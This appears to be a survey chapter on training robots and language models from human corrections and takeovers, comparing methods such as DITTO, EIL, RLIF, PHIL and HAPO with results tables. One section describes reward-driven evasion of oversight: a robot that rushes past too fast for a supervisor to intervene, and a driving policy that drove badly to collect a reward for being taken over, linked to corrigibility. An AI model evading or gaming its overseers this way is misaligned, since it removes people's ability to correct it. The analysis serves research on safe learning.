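The conversion also works in the other direction. A flawless demonstration is equivalent to a list of preferences for it over every alternative, and a language model can supply alternatives without limit. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, use this in a method called DITTO, which adapts a model to one person from fewer than ten examples of their writing:

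1. The model clones the examples for a small number of steps. The result is both the first policy and the reference policy.
2. The current policy writes several responses to each example's prompt.
3. DPO trains the policy on pairs. In 70 per cent of them, the person's text beats a response from the current policy. In 20 per cent it beats a response from an earlier policy, and in the remaining 10 per cent a newer policy's response beats an older one's.
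4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the reference policy unchanged.

Shaikh and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B on seven texts from each of 20 authors, and GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like the author. They also asked 16 people to write four emails each as training examples and then choose between outputs for new email tasks. The table gives the percentage of head-to-head comparisons each method won.

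| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| Cloning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| SPIN, an earlier method that also ranks demonstrations above model outputs | 51.6 | 62.1 | Not tested |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 72.1 |

DITTO's user study comes close to learning from corrections. Participants could start from a draft by GPT-4 and often changed nearly half of it. But DITTO did not use those drafts in training. Its pairs used Mistral's own responses as the worse response.

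DITTO did better when the model generated new responses during training. When Shaikh and colleagues generated them all at the start, its win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70.1 to 57.3 per cent. A log of user edits resembles this weaker version, because each edit comes with only one original, written by the model as it was at the time. Updating the reference policy in each round, as SPIN does, lowered the win rate to 45.8 per cent.

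One of the researchers also compared four demonstrations with 500 ordinary preferences between pairs of Mistral's responses. DPO on the 500 preferences still did worse than DITTO, even when Mistral had first been trained to imitate the demonstrations. This is a single person's data, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a reason to expect the result: DPO gives a model no signal towards good responses that are missing from its pairs. If Mistral never writes in someone's style, it can learn that style from a demonstration or a thorough edit, but not from preferences between its own responses.

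DITTO learns so much from each example by assuming that the person's text is better than anything the model writes. This assumption is reasonable for an email someone has written with care, but not for a draft in which a hurried user fixed only the date.

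## What does the moment of intervention add?

Both readings start from what the person did after stepping in, but the decision to step in at that moment is separate evidence. Suppose the robot arm would take eight seconds to carry the cup, and the person grabs the arm after six. This suggests that the motion was good enough at first and then became bad enough to interrupt. The simplest forms of both readings ignore the apparent approval in those first six seconds.

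The decision whether to intervene also supplies the fixed reference point that Bradley–Terry rewards lack. By choosing to watch or step in, a person shows, at least roughly, where behaviour becomes acceptable. In text, sending a draft unedited is equivalent to not stepping in. Berger and colleagues' data include thousands of unchanged translations, which form no preference pairs but would count here as approval.

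### A threshold for "good enough"

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turn these decisions into constraints on a learned cost. The function Q(s, a) assigns a cost to each action in each state, and the robot takes the cheapest action. With a fixed threshold B, each run provides up to three kinds of constraint:

- While the person leaves the robot alone, its actions should cost no more than B.
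- In a short stretch just before a takeover, its actions should cost more than B.
- During the takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

The learner penalises each violation in proportion to its size:

loss = sum of max(0, Q − B) over good-enough actions + sum of max(0, B − Q) over bad actions + λ × sum of max(0, Q(person's action) − Q(alternative)) over takeovers

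With B = 0, an action the person let pass adds 0.4 to the loss if its cost is 0.4, and nothing if its cost is −0.2. Once an action's cost is below the threshold, lowering it further doesn't reduce this part of the loss. Spencer and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that there are often several acceptable ways to drive a car or move an arm, and that users don't much care which one they get.

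The last constraint comes from reading the correction as a demonstration, and it is the only one HG-DAgger uses. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained on it alone can copy recoveries well and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them. The first two constraints are enough for a policy to learn to avoid bad situations, even if the person only ever presses an emergency stop.

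They tested the method, known as EIL, on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 samples of human control and EIL after 311, while behaviour cloning was still colliding after 1,680 samples. But HG-DAgger wove from side to side, because most of its data came from abrupt recoveries. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

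EIL relies on the person having a sensible and steady threshold for intervening. In simulation, a supervisor who intervened too readily used up effort and kept the car from reaching informative states, while one who rarely intervened taught it very little. When the supervisor was a neural network that scored similar-looking states very differently, EIL learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

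Schmittle and colleagues also assume that an uncorrected action was good enough, but they make no update from it. This avoids reinforcing faults that the teacher missed, but a tolerant teacher is still a problem. In two of their three simulated homes, learning levelled off before the robot behaved as the teacher wanted, because, they say, the teacher's threshold for correcting was too high.

### Learning from takeovers without copying them

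A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has noticed a real fault but has not shown how to drive well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore use the decision to intervene as a reward and do not require the correction itself to be good. The robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

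total reward = −(sum of γᵗ over the steps t that led to a takeover)

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later takeovers less weight. The person's own actions go into the training data as extra experience, but the learner is free to find something better.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used one policy to make the corrections and a separate value function to decide when to step in, so they could combine poor corrections with well-timed interventions. The supervisor stepped in with a probability of about 0.95 when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and about 0.05 otherwise. In the table, a score of 100 represents the performance of a strong reference policy.

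| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

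The comparison with random timing shows how much judging when to intervene matters if the corrector is weak. Random takeovers by a weak corrector gave a score of only 19 on walking but 75 on hopping, so some of the benefit on hopping came from something other than the timing.

RLIF needs supervisors who can recognise bad behaviour, even if they can't act well themselves. When Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's value function less accurate, the learned policy got worse. Apart from a term for learning error, their bound on RLIF's shortfall from the best policy depends on the better of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement and the policy that makes the corrections. The bound for DAgger depends only on the correcting policy. With a human supervisor, RLIF learned to fit a peg with a clearance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded every time. It also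 learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to RLIF. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) found its results unreliable on most of their simulated tasks when data were limited to about 15 runs' worth of interventions, which they suspect was too little for reinforcement learning. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had four people supervise simulated robots on two tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either within the allotted steps. A single −1 per takeover is a sparse signal from which the learner has to work out what to do instead.

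### Scoring the action that the person overrode

When a person takes over a car, the software can still record what the policy would have done at each instant. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use this record to label two actions in the same state, with a value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the policy's:

loss = [Q(s, person's action) − 1]² + [Q(s, policy's action) + 1]² + [Q(s, a) − γ × highest Q in the next state]²

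Here a higher Q is better, and the policy chooses the action with the highest Q. There is no separate reward. The first two terms apply during takeovers. The third applies to all the data, including driving where the person did not intervene, and spreads the labels to states that nobody corrected.

In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, a person used a keyboard to supervise each method, and the researchers then tested the policies on new roads without supervision.

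| Method | Steps of human control | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 46.5% |
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| Proxy value propagation without the third term | 13,500 | 22.0% |

The drop in the last row suggests that spreading the labels accounts for much of the gain. Peng and colleagues ran more repeats of their own method than of the other human-supervised methods, and all scores are from the best saved policy. The gap was smaller in a second simulator, where their method had a 73 per cent success rate, compared with 60 per cent for IWR.

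Unlike RLIF, this method treats the person's action as correct, and Peng and colleagues found that poor human driving damages learning. The method also assumes that the person pays attention throughout.

### Modelling the decision to step in

EIL and RLIF attach fixed meanings to a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık instead model why a person takes over. In their method, MILE, the person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort:

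P(step in) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's predicted action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. The full model averages this probability over the actions the person might take. If c is 1, the cup is full and the arm seems to be heading for the laptop, the person's route may be 2 points better than the one they expect the arm to take. The probability of intervening is then Φ(2 − 1), or 84 per cent. With an empty cup, the gap may be only 0.5, and the probability is Φ(0.5 − 1), or 31 per cent.

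MILE trains the policy network together with a second network that models what the person thinks the robot will do. It has no reward function, so it replaces each difference in value with a difference in the policy's log-probabilities. Half of the loss penalises wrong predictions of when the person stepped in, and the other half is behaviour cloning on what they did. The policy therefore also learns from the person's inaction. If the person did nothing, training shifts the policy towards one under which the robot's expected action was nearly as good as the person's own.

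Given the same number of interventions, MILE matched or beat the other methods on four simulated tasks. But the simulated people stepped in according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. On a real arm with a human supervisor, MILE learned to put a block through a tight hole in 80 per cent of attempts after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained only to classify them.

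### What happens in the seconds before a correction

The methods so far mostly make a yes-or-no judgement at each instant. Wang and Fitzgerald instead form preference pairs from the order of events before an intervention. They report that 120 people made the 876 corrections to a robot arm placing shapes in holes, but the study they cite for the data, by Wang and colleagues, reported 60 participants.

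Two kinds of pair rank the corrected path above the planned one, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. The other two use only the motion before the intervention. Under the *decreasing-value* hypothesis, the motion gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the next. Under the *peak-and-drop* hypothesis, value rises to a peak while the robot seems to make progress, then falls as it goes wrong. Nobody observes the peak, so the learner alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the values.

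The researchers tested each set of learned values in two ways. In goal inference, the model assigned probabilities to about 2,500 possible target positions. The error measures how far these probabilities were from a narrow distribution around the true target, where zero is a perfect match. In forecasting, a second network used the last ten seconds of learned values to predict the time until the person intervened.

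| Pairs | Assumption | Goal-inference error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | The corrected path is better on average | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Timestep | The corrected path is better at every matching point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Decreasing value | Each moment before the intervention is better than the next | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | Value rises to a peak, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

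The learner identified the goal best from corrected paths, but only when it compared them with the planned paths point by point. With the decreasing-value pairs, which gave the best forecasts, it identified the goal fairly well without using the corrected path, and with lower error than with the whole-trajectory pairs. Errors rose when the learner compared every earlier moment with every later one instead of comparing only neighbouring moments. An intervention may therefore reveal more about recent changes than about a ranking of the whole approach.

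Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the timestep and decreasing-value models. The combined model was among the best on both tests, but it was not significantly better than the timestep model at inferring goals or the decreasing-value model at forecasting. It beat a version of MILE they adapted to learn values instead of a policy.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the order of the learned values before forecasting. Errors rose for every model except the timestep model, which had learned nothing from the period before the intervention. The forecasts therefore depended on both how high the values were and how they changed over time. The researchers also ran a test in which they kept some participants out of training. Most results hardly changed, although the timestep model became worse at forecasting and the adapted MILE became worse at inferring goals.

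The models behind these results learned from examples with known goals, and the forecasts used values calculated for the true goal. The low goal errors therefore don't show that a robot could recover an unfamiliar goal from unlabelled corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't train a policy on the learned values, so they didn't test whether a robot that acted on those values would need fewer corrections.

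### When do people actually step in?

Wang and Fitzgerald build the fall in value into their pairs, so their good forecasts support the idea only indirectly. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it more directly, with eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks. They trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to score the robot's behaviour. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. But people tended to take over after the value of the situation had levelled off or fallen for a while. This may also explain why Mandlekar and colleagues saw takeovers cluster at bottlenecks, where robots often get stuck.

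That finding counts against the rule in RLIF's simulations, which compares two actions at one instant, and against MILE, which uses only the current state. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress over a recent window drops below a threshold. Tests with it ranked six learning methods by final success in the same order as tests with real people. Supervisors that stepped in at random or judged single actions matched the ranking from human tests less closely. Six methods are a small sample, and the researchers had tuned the supervisor on human data. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE ignores earlier states and suggest that people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

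When a person intervenes late, it is harder to tell which action was at fault. The movement that sent the cup the wrong way may have happened two seconds before the person grabs the arm. RLIF penalises only the last step, but reinforcement learning passes part of the penalty back to earlier ones. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, an action two seconds before the takeover can receive about 82 per cent of the penalty if it reliably leads to a takeover. EIL labels a fixed window of steps before the takeover as bad. On the small car, this was the last 15 steps, or about three metres, mainly because the car planned 15 steps ahead. If the window is too short, the original mistake is treated as good enough, and if it is too long, good driving is penalised. Showing people a preview of the robot's motion can help them take over sooner in some cases.

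People also miss faults, especially in weak robots, and correct things that aren't wrong, especially in strong ones. In the same study by Wang and colleagues, the threshold for intervening also moved. People were more sensitive to poor behaviour from a competent robot than from an incompetent one, except when the robot's motion was designed to obscure its goal. The researchers had expected people to give a competent robot more leeway. Spencer and colleagues assume a stable boundary between good enough and bad, but a robot that improves during training could change the standard it is learning. EIL would tend to record failures as approved early in training and good behaviour as bad later.

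### What a reward for fewer takeovers encourages

RLIF trains a robot to reduce takeovers, which it can do without behaving well. People step in when they notice a problem, think it worth the effort and have time to act, so takeovers also become less frequent if any of these conditions fails. Suppose the robot can carry the cup past the laptop slowly, on a safe path that makes the person grab the arm one time in ten. It can also rush past too fast for anyone to react, spilling coffee one time in twenty. The expected reward is −0.1 for the slow path and 0 for the fast one. Unless the designer adds a penalty for spills, the robot will learn to take the fast path.

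EIL has a similar weakness, because it treats any fault that the person lets pass as good enough. An assistant trained to minimise how much users edit its drafts could also benefit from errors that users overlook. AI safety researchers discuss the general problem as *corrigibility*, which is whether a system accepts correction. If an agent loses reward when it is interrupted, it has a reason to prevent interruptions.

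The experiments on learning from takeovers provide little evidence of how often robots learn to evade the supervisor instead of improving. In Luo and colleagues' pen-turning task, takeovers became rarer as success rose, as expected if the robot was improving. But the simulated supervisor judged actions with a value function, so the robot could not evade it by moving quickly or blocking its view. A fair test would need human supervisors with real blind spots and a measure of success that doesn't depend on those supervisors.

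The documented failure is the opposite one, in which the policy benefits from being taken over. Peng and colleagues tried giving a reward of +1 for each step under human control, the obvious alternative to their method. The policy learned nothing useful, because it could collect the reward by driving badly enough that the person always took over. Their final method avoids this by assigning −1 to the action the policy would have taken, but the third term of its loss still gives some credit to the step before a takeover, because that step leads to a state where the best action is worth +1. Their driving results suggest that this did little harm.

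Teegavarapu and colleagues also reward the person's actions, as a hint about what to explore, and they designed their method, Q-OIL, to avoid this danger. Suppose each step of human control earns a bonus of 0.5 and finishing the task earns 1. With γ = 0.99, a takeover lasting ten steps is worth about 4.8, so a learner that passes bonuses back to earlier actions in the usual way would learn to get into trouble rather than finish. Q-OIL keeps two estimates of value. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first, so the bonus cannot reach the action that led to the takeover. With two estimates, success in simulation stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with one it fell as the bonus grew.

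Q-OIL fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on two tasks with a pair of real robot arms. The model put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent. The same kind of training without the bonus reached 0 and 30 per cent, though each pouring figure comes from only ten attempts. Q-OIL also needed fewer interventions on both tasks. Its main reward comes from finishing the task, so a robot gains nothing by merely going unnoticed. However, this requires a reliable signal of success, which RLIF was designed to do without.

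## Which reading works better for robots and simulated driving?

Neither reading works better in every case. In the largest controlled comparison, copying the corrections beat preference training by about ten percentage points. In a smaller comparison that used human corrections, preference training did better when people had corrected the robot early, but much worse when the data mixed early and late corrections. In other studies, one reading did clearly better, but the methods compared also differed in other ways, so the results don't show whether the reading caused the difference.

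In a fair test, both learners start from the same policy and train on the same corrections, and only the training objective differs. This is hard to arrange because people usually correct each policy as it learns. A learner that improves faster makes different mistakes and so receives different corrections, and after a few rounds the two datasets differ. Comparing the learners then can help someone with limited time choose which system to teach, but it doesn't show whether a given correction is more useful as a demonstration or as a preference.

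Most preference methods for robots also include a cloning term in their objective. If that term copies the corrections, the method treats them as both demonstrations and preferences, but if it copies only the original demonstrations, the corrections serve only as preferences.

### Turning one takeover into several pairs

A driver who takes over early never reaches the dangerous states ahead, so the learner gets no examples from them. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predicted states. Their method, PPL, works as follows in a driving simulator:

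1. Once a second, the system predicts where the car will go if it repeats its proposed action for ten steps, and shows this path to the person.
2. The person takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.
3. At each step of human control, the system records the person's action and the action the policy would have taken. It then predicts the next L states the car would have reached under the policy's action.
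4. It adds a preference pair for the current state and for each predicted state. In all of them, the person's action beats the policy's.

With L = 4, one step of human steering produces five pairs, but the person supplied only the first. The other four rest on the assumption that the same steering would still be better than the policy's choice up to 0.4 seconds further along the policy's path.

The loss has the same form as CPO's, with a preference term and a cloning term, so it combines both readings. The preference term covers all the pairs, including those in predicted states, while the cloning term covers only the states where the person drove.

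Choosing L involves a trade-off, which Cai and colleagues express as a bound. If β in the preference term is small enough, the policy's shortfall from the human driver is at most proportional to

√(training error + label error) + state mismatch

State mismatch measures how much the states in the pairs differ from those the policy visits. A longer horizon reduces it by covering more of the road ahead. Label error measures how far the recorded actions are from those the person and the policy would choose in the predicted states. It grows with the horizon, since steering left to pass a parked car is wrong once the two cars are side by side. In the driving tests, success rose as the horizon L went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at longer horizons.

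Five students with driving licences and gaming experience took part in the human study. Each method had 10,000 steps of driving, including the steps under human control.

| Method | Steps of human control | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, where the robot asks for help | 3,200 | 45% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

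Proxy value propagation reached 85.7 per cent in Peng and colleagues' own driving study, but with about three times as much human control. The gap in the table therefore shows how the methods compare when they have little data to learn from. It can't be attributed to the objective alone, because each method gathered its own corrections and the methods differ in many other ways.

A second set of experiments comes closer. Here a trained driving policy played the expert, and the researchers removed or replaced parts of PPL.

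| Version | Steps of expert control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 1,800 | 81% |
| Cloning loss only | 2,000 | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 5,800 | 4% |
| Cloning the preferred actions from the pairs | 1,900 | 36% |
| Random action in place of the policy's | 2,300 | 38% |
| DPO as the preference loss | 1,600 | 80% |
| IPO as the preference loss | 2,600 | 35% |

Each version collected its own data, but the full method and the cloning-only version used similar amounts of expert control. Adding the preference loss nearly doubled success.

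That loss also uses predicted states, so the gain could have come from the extra states instead of the comparison. The fourth row is evidence against this, since a learner that copied the expert's actions in the predicted states did no better than one that copied them only where the expert had driven. Copying likely didn't help because it needs the guessed label to be right. The expert's steering from half a second ago may not be the right action in a predicted state, but it is probably better than continuing towards a crash, which is all the comparison requires. The comparison also has to be with the action the policy was about to take, since using a random action instead removed the benefit.

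The preference loss failed when used alone, and the expert drove 58 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues explain that cloning keeps the policy close to the expert's actions. PPL starts without pretraining, so nothing else keeps the policy close to those actions when it is trained only on comparisons.

The choice of preference loss mattered as much as whether one was used. DPO matched the full method, although it needed a reference policy cloned from 10,000 extra expert steps. IPO used the same reference policy but did worse than cloning alone, so testing only IPO would have suggested that the comparisons add nothing.

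PPL also came first on two robot-arm tasks, wiping a table (80 per cent against 58 for the next best) and fitting a ring over a peg (51 against 35). All of this work was in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best action and carries it out accurately.

### Previewing a real robot's mistakes

Jiang and colleagues used previews with a real robot arm. In their method, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), the person wears a headset that shows the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion as two coloured trails above the table, one for each tip of the gripper. The policy makes a new prediction every half second, and the person holds a trigger to take over when the trails lead somewhere bad.

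The policy keeps predicting during a takeover, although the robot no longer follows it. The system pairs each of these predictions with the 1.5 seconds of motion that actually followed, except the one on display when the person lets go, which counts as accepted.

For example, in a two-second takeover that begins just as a new prediction appears, the policy makes predictions at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. The person releases the trigger while the last one is displayed, so the other three become rejected actions. The corrected motion for the third pair runs from 1 to 2.5 seconds, so its final half second is the policy's own movement after the person hands back control.

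This gives the learner the original behaviour from the same physical state as the correction, which a robot without a stored plan normally lacks. After that shared starting state, the two motions may pass through different states. *PreferenceFlow* (2026), which uses similar pairs to steer a policy without retraining it, notes that the person's later actions respond to what happens along the way.

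A diffusion policy cannot readily calculate the probability of an action, so PHIL uses the policy's own imitation loss, ℓ, as a substitute. A low ℓ means that the policy reproduces the motion well. The full objective is

loss = ℓ on the original demonstrations − λ × log σ(β × [ℓ(rejected motion) − ℓ(corrected motion)])

The cloning term covers only the demonstrations the policy started with. Unlike PPL, then, PHIL uses the corrections purely as preferences.

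The experiments covered four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a lemon in a drawer, and cooking a carrot, which meant moving a pot to the stove, putting the carrot in and closing the lid. Jiang and colleagues trained starting policies on three to thirty demonstrations, collected five episodes of corrections for each condition, and tested each resulting policy 25 times.

Averaged over tasks and demonstration set sizes, the success rate was 44.0 per cent with HG-DAgger and 70.3 per cent with PHIL. But HG-DAgger learned from late corrections, which people made without the headset when an error occurred or seemed likely, while PHIL learned from early ones, so the methods differed in both data and objective. Both also differed in the test on X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, where the average success rate was 57.8 per cent with HG-DAgger and 76.9 per cent with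 PHIL.

### Changing one thing at a time

Jiang and colleagues then used the smallest demonstration sets to separate the two factors. In the table, "mixed" means two early and three late episodes from the same recordings. For early corrections, cloning and preference training used the same corrected motions. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Corrections | Training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
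|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting policy | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Early | Cloning | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Early | Preference | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Late | Cloning | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Late | Preference | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Mixed | Cloning | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Mixed | Preference | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

On these small datasets, switching from cloning with late corrections to preference training with early corrections raises success by 17 points on average. The effect of each change depends on the other. Early corrections add 3 points with cloning but 23 with preference training. Compared with cloning, preference training lowers success by 6 points when corrections are late and raises it by 14 when they are early.

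Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so only large differences can be distinguished from chance. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/25), which is 10 points when p is 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 14 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 28. The largest gain from preference training on early corrections, 28 points on the towel task, only just reaches that margin. The 24-point gain on the carrot task falls short of it, and the 4-point gain on the lemon task equals one more successful trial.

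Averaging over four tasks halves the margin of error to about 14 points or slightly less. The 14-point advantage with early corrections is therefore at the edge of what chance could produce, and the 6-point disadvantage with late corrections is well within that range. Only the 40-point deficit with mixed corrections is far outside it.

These margins account only for chance in the test trials. Five new episodes of corrections, or another training run on the same five, might change the results, particularly for the mixed data. Oddly, preference training did worse on the mixture than on either type of data alone, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. Late corrections often begin by backing away from an error, whereas early ones continue the task, so the two kinds of pair may train the policy toward different actions in similar situations. An unstable training run could also be responsible.

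Cloning on the mixture, at 52 per cent, came within 2 points of the best preference result. Someone who can collect both kinds of correction has little reason, on these data, to prefer the more complicated objective.

Early corrections had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. In a separate test of cloned policies, the researchers counted recovery motions that the robot made when nothing had gone wrong. Over 120 successful episodes for each kind of correction, policies trained on late corrections made 214 needless recoveries, nearly two per episode, while those trained on early corrections made 21. Policies trained on late corrections made fewer needless recoveries as the number of ordinary demonstrations grew. On the banana task, they made 21 in ten episodes with three demonstrations and 9 with nine demonstrations.

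Early corrections reduced needless recoveries but did not reliably increase successes, raising the average for cloning by only 3 points. Hu and colleagues' argument for teaching robots to recover may explain part of this, since a policy that has never seen a recovery may be unable to recover from a real error.

### Comparing two actions in the same state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, held the data fixed more strictly. Their drone follows a river using a camera. At each step it proposes an action, and a human overseer either allows that action or substitutes another. Each override gives a preference pair in a single state, with the human's action ranked above the drone's.

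In simulation, the team collected five flights with the same novice policy, a total of 846 steps with 144 overrides. Every method started from that policy and trained on those flights, so differences between methods come from how they learn. The team compared these approaches:

- **Cloning.** The team tested HG-DAgger and IWR.
- **Direct preference.** The policy learns to make the human's action more likely than its own proposal. One version has no reference policy and another uses DPO.
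- **Learned reward.** The pairs train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then uses it to improve the policy in states where the human did not step in.
- **Hybrid.** The policy learns directly from the pairs where the human stepped in and from the learned reward everywhere else.

The hybrid earned the highest average reward and varied least between starting points. Direct preference training without a reference policy came second, ahead of both cloning methods, while DPO did poorly. The team suspects that DPO's comparison with a reference policy made its updates too small for such a limited dataset.

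This is the clearest result in favour of the preference reading, but the test was small. The final evaluation started the drone from the same five points used when the overseer was correcting it, so it gives little evidence of how the drone would perform on unfamiliar stretches of river. The team also used the hybrid method to fly a real drone along 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana. The overseer had to step in less often on later flights, but the team didn't fly the route with any other method for comparison.

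A pure preference loss worked here but failed in PPL because the drone's policy already had some training and its actions were simple, with three settings each for height, turning, forward motion and sideways motion. If training makes one setting less likely, the probability can shift only to the other two. A car's steering and acceleration can take any value in a range, so the probability can shift to many more values, most of which nobody has compared with anything.

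### Using the rejected action to set a tolerance

That problem should get worse as actions become more complex, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*. Adding a DPO loss to cloning left the success rate at 63.3 per cent when a robot pushed a T-shaped block across a table, but cut it from 93.4 to 51.8 per cent when two arms had to lift an object together. The researchers suggest that ranking one motion above another leaves too many other motions unconstrained.

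Their own method uses the rejected action differently. It treats every action close enough to the person's as acceptable, and the distance between the two actions decides what counts as close:

distance(action, person's action) ≤ r × distance(robot's action, person's action)

If the person moved the gripper 10 centimetres away from where the robot wanted it and r is 0.1, anything within 1 centimetre of the person's position is acceptable. The learner generates actions from its current policy, replaces any that fall outside this limit with the person's action, and then clones the result. It can therefore keep a good action of its own instead of copying the person's exactly. At r = 0, the method becomes ordinary cloning.

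This is between reading a correction as a demonstration and reading it as a preference. It assumes that the right action is close to the corrected one, which a preference alone does not imply, but not that the corrected action is perfect.

The tests used four simulated tasks and a simulated teacher that sometimes had random noise in its corrections.

| Training | Average success, accurate corrections | Average success, noisy corrections |
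|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sets | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Cloning | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus DPO | 69.1% | 62.1% |

Each learner gathered its own corrections during training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the objective. Li and colleagues also set r to 0.1 for the accurate teacher and 0.6 for the noisy one, which requires some knowledge of how noisy the teacher is. However, they found that performance was stable over a wide range of r values.

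In a fairer comparison, a real robot arm fitted a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. Both methods trained on the same 50 demonstrations and 40 episodes of human corrections. From the hard starting positions, the set method succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts and cloning in 23. Chance variation between attempts probably doesn't explain a gap that large. However, each method continued from its own pretrained policy, and the person had corrected only the set method's mistakes, so the corrections may have suited its policy better.

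In a longer task, assembling a small round table, both methods did better with corrections than with a similar amount of new demonstration data. The corrections clustered around the difficult insertions, whereas 41 per cent of the steps in the demonstrations were spent tightening the parts, which was not the main bottleneck.

### Preference training for vision-language-action models

Pairs of actions from the same state are hard to collect on a real robot, because once the robot has knocked a part over, it cannot go back and try the other action. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore label single actions as good or bad. They label the robot's last ten actions before each human takeover as bad and all other actions, including the person's, as good.

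Their method, HAPO, builds on an earlier loss called KTO. Let L be an action's log-ratio, as in DPO, and let z measure how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. Training tries to increase

σ(L − z) for good actions and σ(z − L) for bad actions

HAPO gives more weight to good actions the model still gets wrong and bad actions it still comes close to. This resembles EIL's labels. It isn't quite the preference reading, because the bad actions come from before the takeover and are not the ones the person's actions replaced.

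The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model that outputs movements as tokens, on four simulated tasks. All the methods began with the same model and learned from human interventions in 50 runs per task.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.5% |
| Cloning | 39.0% |
| Cloning with more weight on takeovers | 39.5% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| HAPO | 48.0% |

The methods shared a model and data, so this is a reasonable test of the objective, but the differences are small. HAPO led cloning by 9 points, which is within the 95 per cent margin of about 10 points for a difference between two averages at 50 trials per task. DPO's poor score is weak evidence of how it would do with real corrections, because its rejected actions were the model's predictions with random noise added rather than mistakes that someone had corrected.

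HAPO's advantage was larger on a real robot that had to fit a square part onto a peg. HAPO succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 trials in familiar conditions, compared with 65 per cent for cloning. When the researchers moved the peg to unfamiliar positions, HAPO succeeded in 55 per cent of trials and cloning in 10 per cent.

HAPO also preserved old skills. After the simulated model had adapted to altered scenes, its average on the original versions of three tasks fell from 39.3 to 30.7 per cent with cloning but rose to 45.3 per cent with HAPO. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference policy, which discourages large changes. A designer could add a similar restraint to cloning, so the result does not show that comparing good and bad actions preserved the skills.

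### The largest controlled comparison

Cloning did much better in a test by Wang, Ye and colleagues (*SimPT*, 2026), who built a simulation platform that produces corrections automatically. When the robot fails a task, the platform rewinds the simulation to a saved moment and a scripted motion planner completes the task from there. If the planner fails too, the platform tries again from an earlier moment.

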